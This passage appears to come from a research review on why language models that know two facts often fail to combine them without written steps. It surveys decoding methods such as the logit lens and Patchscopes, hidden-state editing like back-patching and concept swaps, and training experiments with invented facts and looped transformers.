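The logit lens is the decoder least likely to compute the value itself. It isn't trained on the question under study, so it can't have learned to multiply 37 by 24. If "888" ranks high, the state already points towards that token. The lens can still pick up associations or a word that the model is about to print. Adding a second model to interpret the results brings back some of the risk, so Brauer and colleagues had to check how much their judge contributed. The tuned lens, a variant that learns a linear map from a middle layer to the last one, may do some of the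 computation of the layers it skips.

Patchscopes needs no training either, but its decoder is an entire language model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompts such as "The largest city in x", replacing x with a hidden state taken from the last token of "United States". When the model answers "New York City", the hidden state may have identified only the country, because the model can retrieve the city itself while processing the prompt.

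Li and colleagues confirmed that the second run can supply facts. They took hidden states from a Llama model and inserted them into a copy trained on biographies of invented people. Patchscopes then produced the right country for 24% of the people and the right board game for 50%. These figures are inflated, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got one attempt per layer. But the first model could not have supplied the facts, because it had never been trained on the biographies.

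Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on failed two-hop questions and recovered the bridge entity from hidden states at the song title in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. They prompted the model to describe x, which leaves less to look up than a question about its largest city. But the model could still start from a state that represents the song and look up the performer during the second run. The test was also lenient, because for a model with 32 layers they inserted each state at every layer and sampled three continuations each time, giving nearly 100 chances to recover the entity per state and about 3,000 per question.

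In the five smaller models, the bridge first became readable between layers 5 and 12 on average, which counts against the idea that the second run did the whole lookup. If it had, the bridge should be readable from the first layer for a one-word title like "Imagine". The delay is less informative for longer titles, since the model first has to combine the words into a name, as it did with "Diana, Princess of Wales".

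Biran and colleagues prefer Patchscopes to probes because, if the model can extract the bridge in a second run, it could plausibly have done so while answering the question. That is a good reason to trust Patchscopes over an outside decoder. But a state taken from layer 30 and inserted at layer 3 goes through almost all of the model's layers again. The result therefore shows what the model could do with more layers, and a lack of layers may be why it failed.

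### The answer or the next word

A decoder that computes nothing itself can still mislead researchers by reading something other than what they intended. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied probes that predict a model's final answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. They suspected that these probes might be reading the word the model was about to write, although researchers often treat a probe's success as a sign that the model has already decided on its answer.

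They used logic puzzles with several candidate answers, where the model often names a wrong candidate before reaching the right one. In runs that ended correctly, they took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these states to predict the candidate about to be named, and a second probe of the same design to predict the final answer.

| Model and task | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
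|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The last row is weaker evidence because it includes some positions after the model had named its final answer. On the synthetic puzzles, the probe's accuracy on Qwen's final answer was 18% at sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before.

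A poor score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the model's own vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state, then retrained the probe. In Qwen, the probe found the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Even the weakest planted signal was easier to read than whatever the states originally contained. The model might still have encoded the final answer in a different form from the planted vector.

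In another setting the order was reversed. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with extended reasoning on, and used probes that could read all the hidden states up to that point. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 63 points, and the probe for the next option beat it by 23. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option.

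Nobody knows which difference between the two settings caused the reversal, because the model, task, probe and choice of positions all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but on the synthetic puzzles their new probes for the next candidate barely learned anything. They warn that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

On the 102 exam questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was trained on the model's answers. One trained on correct answers might have predicted the correct answer more often, but a probe that predicts what the model will say can't be used to detect the correct answer.

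This confound affects some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. At the last token of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", "Lennon" may be readable simply because the model is about to give his name as its wrong answer. That explanation doesn't apply to a number readable at a filler dot, or to "Lennon" at the song title, because the model is not about to output either one there.

### Controls for a computed but unused intermediate

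Anyone who claims that a model computed an intermediate value and then failed to use it should be able to show that the result passes these checks:

1. The decoder works on entities or pairs of numbers that it did not see in training.
2. The same kind of decoder does much worse when it sees only the inputs, and when it has to learn random labels or a calculation the model has no reason to perform.
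3. It picks the true value over wrong ones with similar associations, such as Lennon over McCartney.
4. If the decoder is itself a language model, it can't produce the value from a state that only identifies the question's subject, such as the input vector for "Imagine".
5. The value is readable in the failed runs taken separately, and not just because the model is about to print it.
6. Where the decoder finds nothing, it can still find a planted signal.
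7. Changing the value during the run leaves the answer unchanged.

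## Editing hidden states to test whether the intermediate is used

Researchers test whether a decodable bridge affected the answer by editing the model's hidden states and checking whether the answer changes. Much of this work responds to an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions that models got wrong even though they answered each hop correctly on its own.

### The failures and what Patchscopes found in them

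Biran and colleagues wrote their questions by picking bridge entities with many entries in Wikidata, then joining a fact that leads to the bridge with one that leads away from it. They tested two models each from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. Their check for shortcuts also dropped any question that a model could answer from a prompt like "The spouse of the performer is", to catch models that simply name a popular person. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 of the 82,020 questions for each model.

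The researchers sampled failures where the model got each hop right separately, taking up to 50 for each type of bridge entity, for a total of 202 to 595 per model. They compared these with 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly.

The table shows how often Patchscopes recovered the bridge at the song title and the correct answer at the last token. The last two columns show how often back-patching, a technique explained below, corrected the failures.

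| Model | Bridge found, successes | Bridge found, failures | Answer found, failures | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 47% | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 33% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 65% | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 52% | 63% | 62% |

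The bridge was nearly as easy to find in failures as in successes, and in Pythia 6.9B it was slightly easier to find in failures. A missing bridge therefore can't be the main difference between failures and successes, unless Patchscopes itself often completed the first lookup.

The correct answer was decodable in a third to two-thirds of the failures, which is more surprising. The model may have computed "Yoko Ono" and then given another name a higher probability. Or the hidden state at "is" may have encoded only that Lennon's spouse was needed, and Patchscopes may have produced the name by running that state through more layers.

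### Back-patching

Back-patching gives the model extra layers on purpose. For the Imagine question it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state of one token at a later layer, say the state of "is" at layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, but at an earlier layer, say layer 8, overwrite the state of "is" with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue from there and see what it answers.

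Biran and colleagues did this with different pairs of layers, separately at the tokens "Imagine" and "is". They counted a failure as corrected if at least one pair produced the right answer, which happened in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token.

The inserted state comes from the same model running on the same question, so the edit doesn't supply the fact that Lennon is the performer. If a corrected answer isn't due to chance, the failed run already contained enough information to reach Yoko Ono with more layers.

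Biran and colleagues take this as support for their view that the model resolves the bridge too late, after it has passed the layers that store information about Lennon's marriage. Moving the late state back to an earlier layer lets those layers use it.

The pattern of successful patches partly fits this explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "is" worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. A smaller experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave similar results. They tested the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna on 46 two-step questions for which it could answer each step. Inserting states into layers 6 to 16 worked best, and moving a state to the same or an earlier layer succeeded more often than moving it to a later one.

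The best patches at "Imagine" in LLaMA 2 13B, however, took their states from the lower layers, where the model is still resolving who performed the song. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model a better chance of completing the first hop. Those corrections are therefore weaker evidence that the second hop came too late.

The timing of the bridge gives only modest support to the idea that its late appearance caused the failures. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and layer 8.9 in the successes. The differences in the other models were about two layers or less, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

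The researchers also looked for the layer at which information moves from "Imagine" to "is", partly by blocking attention between the two tokens in windows of seven layers. In five of the six models, they detected this transfer at an earlier layer in failures than in successes. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, it came at layer 7.5 on average, well before the bridge was readable, so information about the song may have reached the last token before the model had identified the performer. But the blocking test counted any change in the generated text for failures, while for successes it counted only the loss of the correct answer. The looser test for failures could make the transfer look earlier than it was.

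### How often would the same search find a wrong answer?

A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the second layer comes before the first. If every patch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

which is about the rate in the smaller LLaMA models. Luck of this simple kind can't explain all the results. The 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B has 3,160 pairs, so the same odds would correct 96% of its failures, and the actual figure was 58%. But patches between neighbouring layers tend to have similar effects, so nobody knows how many independent tries the search amounts to.

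The right control would run the same search for a wrong answer. For each failure, researchers would choose a plausible wrong name, such as Linda McCartney, to which the model had assigned about the same probability as Yoko Ono. They would then count how often back-patching between some pair of layers makes the model output that name. If the search produced the wrong name in 5% of cases and the correct one in 45%, back-patching would clearly favour the correct answer. If the rates were similar, it would only be producing plausible names, whether or not they were correct.

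Biran and colleagues do not report this control, and neither do two later papers that take up their explanation, *Layer-Order Inversion* and *Back Attention* (2025, discussed below). The correction rates should therefore count as upper limits on how often extra layers help for the proposed reason.

They found that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers, but this means only that patching between at least one pair of layers preserved each answer. A patch that barely changes the run would also do that, so the result doesn't fill the gap.

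*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how much the findings depend on choosing interventions by their results. Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of the questions correctly when it had to answer at once. When the researchers inserted single states from its written reasoning, on average only 17% of these insertions led to the right answer, so a typical insertion made the model less accurate.

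For each question, the researchers then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Rotating the model's last prompt state to point in the resulting direction raised accuracy to 85%. But averaging these directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

Rotating the state towards the average failed state lowered accuracy to 9%, so disturbing the state is not enough to produce this gain. But the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states, so each direction may encode its question's answer or a step towards it. This experiment also lacks a comparison with states chosen because they produce a particular wrong answer.

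Even if most of the corrections are genuine, lateness may not explain them. *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that models make early guesses at the answer. If so, putting a late state into an early layer could help by strengthening the right guess, even if the upper layers held all the necessary facts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides better evidence for a deadline. It varied when the correct bridge was inserted while keeping its content fixed, and found that inserting it too late no longer helped. This result does not explain why training would leave facts out of reach in the late layers.

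### Erasing the bridge and repairing the second hop

A more direct test of use is to remove the bridge and see whether the answer suffers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, did this in LLaMA 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B. They took the hidden state h at the last token and used the logit lens to get a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. They then lowered the scores for the pieces of the bridge's name to the minimum, left the others alone, and calculated the state that would come closest to giving these new scores:

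h* = h + (v* − v) · W⁺

Here v is the list of original scores, v* is the altered list, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix. W⁺ converts a change in scores back into a change in the state. In both models, erasing the bridge in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer. Erasing the same number of random word-pieces had almost no effect.

This is evidence that the models use the bridge, but the control is weak. A state in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so the edit can't change the score of "Lennon" without disturbing related words, perhaps including "Ono". Erasing "McCartney" would be a fairer comparison than erasing a random word. The result is also an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the bridge affected the answer in failed runs.

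Li and colleagues studied the failures separately. They sorted the errors in a set of 200 two-hop questions by what the model answered:

| Question | Bridge | Right answer | Model's answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | Donna Summer | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
| Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | France | Emmanuel Macron | France | 36% |
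| Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | United States | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
| Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | Association football | England | Italy | 12% |

They then applied the logit lens to these four examples. Donna Summer never appeared. France appeared in the middle layers, but more weakly than when the question named the country. In the "Work from Home" question, the United States appeared only at the last layer, which fits the idea of a late bridge. Association football also appeared weakly, and the model seems to have gone straight from Chinaglia to Italy, where he was born. The shares describe types of wrong answer, so they don't show, for example, that Donna Summer's absence is typical of 15% of failures.

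To locate the fault, the researchers ran the model on the second hop alone and copied activations from that run into the failed one. For the Imagine question, the second-hop prompt would be "The spouse of John Lennon is". The probability of the right answer rose most when they replaced the attention output at the last token around layers 18 and 19, which are roughly the layers where erasing the bridge did the most harm.

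Their repair method, CREME, makes this change permanent. It edits the weights of one attention layer so that the input from the combined question produces the output from the second-hop question, while disturbing other inputs as little as possible. That output could contain the answer, Yoko Ono, as well as the bridge, Lennon, so correcting the model's answer to the combined question doesn't show that the model needed a better bridge.

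Questions that share only the first hop are more informative. The creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin is Edgar Allan Poe, but LLaMA 2 gave Dupin's own nationality, French, as the creator's. After the researchers' edit corrected that answer, the model also changed its answer about where the creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. The edit must have strengthened something about Poe that applied to both questions.

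On average, though, the edits helped far less on other questions with the same first hop. In LLaMA 2, they raised the probability of the right answer by 127% on those questions, compared with 1,700% on the edited questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from importing the answer.

Li and colleagues come close to the control that back-patching lacks, because they checked what happened to the model's original wrong answer. CREME left its probability about the same. Two rival methods, one of which injects the bridge's name directly into the hidden states, clearly raised it. In LLaMA 2, the right answer outscored the original wrong one in 60% of cases before any edit, 63% after injecting the name and 88% after CREME. (The starting figure is high for failed questions, presumably because the score averages over all the word-pieces in an answer.)

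Injecting the name also made the original question's correct answer many times more likely on unrelated questions, where that answer was wrong. An edit can therefore make the correct answer more likely without improving the reasoning that should lead to it.

### When the model prints the bridge

The most common error in that set was to give the bridge as the answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) reports the same problem in LLaMA 2 7B with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The bridge is Maria, the correct answer is her husband Leopold, and a model that ignored "mother" might say Constanze, Mozart's wife. Across 568 questions about people, the model preferred the correct answer in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation in 5.3%.

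The word order makes this mistake more likely. A transformer computes each hidden state only from the current and earlier tokens, so its state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the first case the correct answer is "Maria", so the upper layers at that position already favour her name. When the last token attends to those layers, it receives this bias towards "Maria" along with the information needed to find Leopold.

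Yu and colleagues traced which neurons, at which layers and tokens, raised the probability of the output. In the failures, the upper layers at the token "mother" had an unusually strong influence. The last token used their output at around layer 28 of 32, which left only a few layers to look up Maria's husband. Those layers made Leopold more likely, but they made Maria even more likely.

This result fits Biran and colleagues' view that the bridge appears late, but not their view that the late layers lack the second fact. Yu and colleagues found that layers from about 20 upwards hold knowledge connecting a person and a relation to an answer. The model begins the second hop, but the signal for its result is weaker than the signal for the bridge.

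Their remedy, an added component called back attention, resembles back-patching. After an ordinary run, it lets an early layer read hidden states from later layers at any position, and the model then repeats the run with that information. The component learns what to copy, so nobody has to try every pair of layers for each question.

Adding back attention at the sixth layer raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 11.5% to 47.8% on the questions that Biran and colleagues built, and three other models made similar gains. On the Mozart question, the last token attended to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the researchers' analysis had located the late information about Maria.

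The original models had no such training, so part of the gain could come from practice with this kind of question. A component of the same size that reads only from the usual layers would be a fairer comparison. Two arithmetic experiments suggest that the extra depth matters. A one-layer transformer trained on sums scored 83.8% without back attention and 93.8% with it, slightly above the 92.5% of a two-layer transformer. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, back attention helped most at the sixth layer and steadily less above it, as expected if the benefit comes from having more layers left to run.

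### Replacing one intermediate with another

If the model answers correctly after the right bridge is added or strengthened, that doesn't prove it used the bridge, because many other changes could have the same effect. Swapping Lennon for Beyoncé is a stricter test, because the model would otherwise be unlikely to answer Jay-Z.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. Some of these responded to Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features almost unchanged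 but made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. It evidently uses the state to find the capital, although they also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

One example can't show how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

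Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a larger test, using the same kind of swap that replaced "spider" with "ant". The Jacobian lens assigns each word a direction in the model's hidden states. To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction is present and swap the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

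V contains the two directions, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers made this swap at every token for 50 two-hop prompts, drawing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

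These figures avoid the problem of the arbitrary answer, because the random draw sets in advance which answer counts as a success. An edit that only disturbed the model in a nonspecific way would rarely produce the number of legs on the animal drawn.

The replacement could still work because it also encodes its own answer, for example if the direction for "ant" partly encoded "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of edit took effect. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model apparently still had to compute the answer from them.

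In a follow-up with 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate by averaging hidden states over many prompts that imply it. Only 10% to 15% of its variance lay along Jacobian lens directions, yet swapping that part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the lens part at its original value. A linear probe could therefore read the intermediate from the remainder, even though the remainder has little effect of its own on the answer.

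### Three ways to fail with both facts known

A model that knows both facts can fail because it never forms the bridge, because it forms the bridge but doesn't use it to look up the second fact, or because it uses the bridge and a later step goes wrong. The edits described above can distinguish these cases if researchers apply them to the failed run itself. For the Imagine question, they should have the following results:

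| What went wrong | Swap Lennon for Beyoncé | Other edit that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never formed the bridge | No Lennon to swap, and the answer stays the same | Insert Lennon early enough for the second lookup |
| It formed the bridge but didn't use it | The wrong answer stays the same | Move the model's own state to an earlier layer |
| It used the bridge, but a later step failed | The answer changes to Jay-Z or someone else connected with Beyoncé | Copy late attention outputs from "The spouse of John Lennon is" |

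The swap is the most informative of these edits. Inserting Lennon early could correct the first two failures, and back-patching might correct all three, since the model can retry any step it missed during a second pass. We therefore can't tell how often each failure occurs from the rates that Biran and colleagues report. For the swap, researchers should choose a replacement whose combined question the model answers correctly. Otherwise, the model might fail to say "Jay-Z" just because it can't answer the combined question about Beyoncé.

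A model that prints "John Lennon" needs a further test, since the swap would probably make it print "Beyoncé". Researchers could instead erase Lennon's name in the last few layers, after any second lookup. If "Yoko Ono" then became the top prediction, the second lookup had worked and "John Lennon" had merely outscored its result, as Yu and colleagues' account would predict. If an unrelated name became the top prediction, the second lookup probably never happened.

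The swaps in Anthropic's two studies come mostly from questions the models answer correctly, so they show that models use intermediates when they succeed. The experiments that back-patched states or replaced attention outputs targeted failures, and Brauer and colleagues transplanted key-value caches into some failed runs. But none of these experiments separates the intermediate from everything else in the copied states.

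An unchanged answer would also be hard to interpret, because swaps often don't work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a separate experiment that swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 types of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. The misses were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, and swaps of number words did badly. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens direction for them may be slightly wrong. Before concluding that the model did not use the bridge in a failed run, researchers should therefore check that the same swap changes the answer in successful runs where the bridge is represented about as strongly.

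## Training experiments on why known facts fail to combine

If a model's upper layers can't look up a person's spouse, something in training must have caused this. The cause is hard to find in a published model because outsiders rarely know which facts appeared together in its training text. Researchers therefore train models on facts about invented people. No document connects an invented person with their spouse's birthplace unless the researchers write one, so they can rule out memorised answers. They also know exactly how the model encountered each fact.

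### New facts that models recall but don't combine

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data included each fact separately and the combined question about the spouse's birthplace, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for testing. They wrote each training item in 30 ways, which made 68,580 questions with answers.

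They used this data to fine-tune (further train) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers also measured how much probability Llama and Qwen gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken from another test question, so these models were not even close to the answer.

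The order in which the model stores the facts does not seem to explain the failure. If the model stored Hay's birthplace in lower layers than Russ's marriage, it would identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But the order should be right about half the time by luck, so this alone would leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts only in roughly the first 12 layers and the second facts only in the next 12, and accuracy stayed at chance.

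They then trained Llama to make the bridge readable at layer 10 of 32. This worked for the pairs whose combined questions were in the training data, but not for the test pairs. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred at the first hop, before the model had a bridge to use.

Llama did answer some test questions correctly when both facts in a pair always appeared in the same training document. However, it could have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions them in that order, so it may have answered without two lookups. Without fine-tuning, Llama also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with ten other pairs.

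The best evidence of latent reasoning comes from pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. Llama could already name Martin Odersky as the creator of Scala, but no text it was trained on connected him with Nadia.

Across 63 kinds of question, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. Even if all its correct answers came from questions where it recalled both facts, it failed on about 70% of such questions (1 − 20/65). It can combine facts it learned separately, but not reliably.

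### One form as an output, another as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents Hay differently as an answer and as the subject of a question. When it learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce a hidden state that makes the output step favour "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the vector that represents "Hay" at the first layer. Nothing in this training requires the hidden state to resemble that vector. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the model prints "Hay" and then reads it as an ordinary input word.

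Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found such a mismatch in a small model trained from scratch. They took the hidden state the model had produced for a bridge entity as an answer and inserted it where the entity's name would appear in a second-hop question. The model could not answer. They then added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the equivalent of "Hay is Hay". After this, the model could combine facts it had never seen combined.

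These examples may work by creating a shortcut. They even helped a one-layer model, which can't do two lookups in sequence. In that model, training linked "Russ" directly to "Showing", based on what the model had learned about "Hay". *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that in a similar simplified setting, two-hop reasoning fails without such examples. With them, the representations of the first entity and the bridge become similar, so what the model learned about the bridge carries over. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as they increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine. This makes sense, because Russ's representation can't closely resemble those of his spouse, boss and teacher at once.

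Ordinary text repeats many names, and Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has a similar effect to these added examples. That may be why Llama could use Scala as a bridge but not Hay.

### Why the second fact needs practice

Another explanation concerns where the model stores each fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop combinations of 95% of those facts, holding back some combinations for testing. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data but had never scored above 9.2% on the test combinations. It took roughly 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right. Improvement long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking.

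The other 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. Even after 2 million training steps, the model could not combine these facts with each other. Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers look up the bridge and the upper layers look up the second fact, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. Training creates this copy only for facts that appear as the second hop of a practised combination.

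A comparison task supports this explanation. When the model had to pick which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute such as age, it succeeded even with facts it had seen only on their own. It can look up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much information models can store. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which gives these totals:

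- one copy of each fact: 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits
- two copies: 340,000 bits
- every two-hop answer memorised separately: 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10 = 2,890,000 bits

Earlier research found that transformers store about 2 bits per parameter. On that assumption, models answering without written steps behaved most like models storing two copies of each fact, while models using written steps behaved like models storing one. The estimate is rough, since the researchers measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts, but the models' successes and failures on held-out questions also fit the two-copy explanation. However, probes did not detect the bridge entity even in models that combined facts successfully.

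### Following two invented facts through eight layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, gives the most detailed account of this failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used an eight-layer model and 40,000 invented facts, and trained the model on each fact individually. They included 38,000 of the facts in 273,600 practice combinations and left the other 2,000 out. Their four test sets differ in which of the two facts came from the practised group, following a design by Ye, Yao and colleagues in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). The table compares the ordinary model with a looped version, explained below.

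| First fact practised in combinations? | Second fact practised in combinations? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | near 0% | 97% |
| No | No | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model therefore fails whenever no combined question in its training used the second fact. Suppose it learns that Marek's teacher is Ilse and that Ilse's hometown is Dorvan. The second fact appears in training as the three symbols Ilse, hometown, Dorvan. For the combined question, the input is Marek, teacher, hometown, and the model has to predict Dorvan.

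The lower layers look up the single fact about Ilse. By layer 5, the hidden state at "hometown" already represents Dorvan, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the hidden state at layer 5. Blocking attention from "hometown" to "Ilse" in layers 6 to 8 made little difference.

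For the combined question, the model has identified Ilse at the position of "teacher" by layer 5. The upper layers then have to move that information to "hometown" and look up where she comes from. Blocking attention between those two positions in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to almost zero on combinations the model could otherwise answer.

Suppose the training data also includes a combination about Tomas, whose sister is Ilse. To learn that the hometown of Tomas's sister is Dorvan, the upper layers must learn to map their representation of Ilse to Dorvan. They can then do the same for Marek's teacher, as long as both questions produce a similar representation of Ilse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the bridge's hidden state with one that a different fact had produced for the same entity. As training went on, the model answered correctly after this swap increasingly often,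 and its accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time.

Without the example about Tomas, the upper layers are never trained to do that lookup. They learn only to pass on "Dorvan" after the lower layers have found it. When the question is about Marek's teacher, the lower layers correctly identify Ilse as the bridge, but the upper layers can't get from Ilse to Dorvan. The model therefore answers wrongly, even though it has learned both facts.

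Zhang and colleagues also supplied the missing practice directly by training the upper layers to produce the answers to the 2,000 facts from the layer-5 hidden states for entities and relations. This substantially improved accuracy on the two test sets where it had been near zero, although the training still included no combined questions about those facts.

Ye and colleagues had earlier found the same dependence by excluding certain facts from the second hop of all practised combinations. The model then failed on combinations that needed those facts second but did as well as before on the others. They also found that being able to decode a bridge is poor evidence that the model can use it. Early in training, they could decode 92% of the bridges that came from practised facts, but the model could answer hardly any new combinations, and moving a bridge's hidden state into another question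 almost never produced the matching answer.

### Reusing the layers

Zhang and colleagues turned their model into a looped transformer by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The layers that store Ilse's hometown as a single fact then run again after the model has identified Ilse, so the model doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

The shared weights also make the representations more similar. In the ordinary model, the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of −0.003 to the layer-1 state produced by the entity's own name, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

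On natural-language questions based on Wikidata, the looped model scored 79% when only the first fact had appeared in practised combinations, and 66% when neither had. Size also matters, as a looped model with only four layers scored about 10% on the hardest test set with invented facts.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found a similar benefit with a four-layer block. After one pass, it couldn't combine facts it had seen only separately. Models trained with two or more passes could, but only after long training. More passes also let models answer longer chains than those they had trained on, and one model trained on up to 12 hops reached 19. But too many passes made the right answer stand out less, which the researchers call overthinking.

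But looping does not always solve the problem of form. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped model on two separate networks of facts, each with 500 entities. The training included combinations of facts from only one network. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new combinations from that network, but only 8.3% from the other.

In both cases, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. So the bridge was readable in nearly all the model's failures, and the second pass used the same layers that had learned the second fact. However, the bridge's hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the input vector for the same entity.

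Fu and colleagues then changed that hidden state between the two passes without any further training:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α · Norm(W[b])

Here h is the hidden state, b is the entity that the logit lens ranks first, W[b] is the input vector for that entity, and Norm rescales that vector. The value of α sets how much of the hidden state the input vector replaces, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the second network from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both networks.

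This is strong evidence that the form of the bridge caused most of these failures. The model's own hidden state determines which entity the edit inserts, so the researchers did not supply the right bridge. Unlike back-patching, the edit also doesn't require finding a pair of layers that happens to work for each question. But it resembles a written step, since it converts the hidden state into a word and gives that word back to the model.

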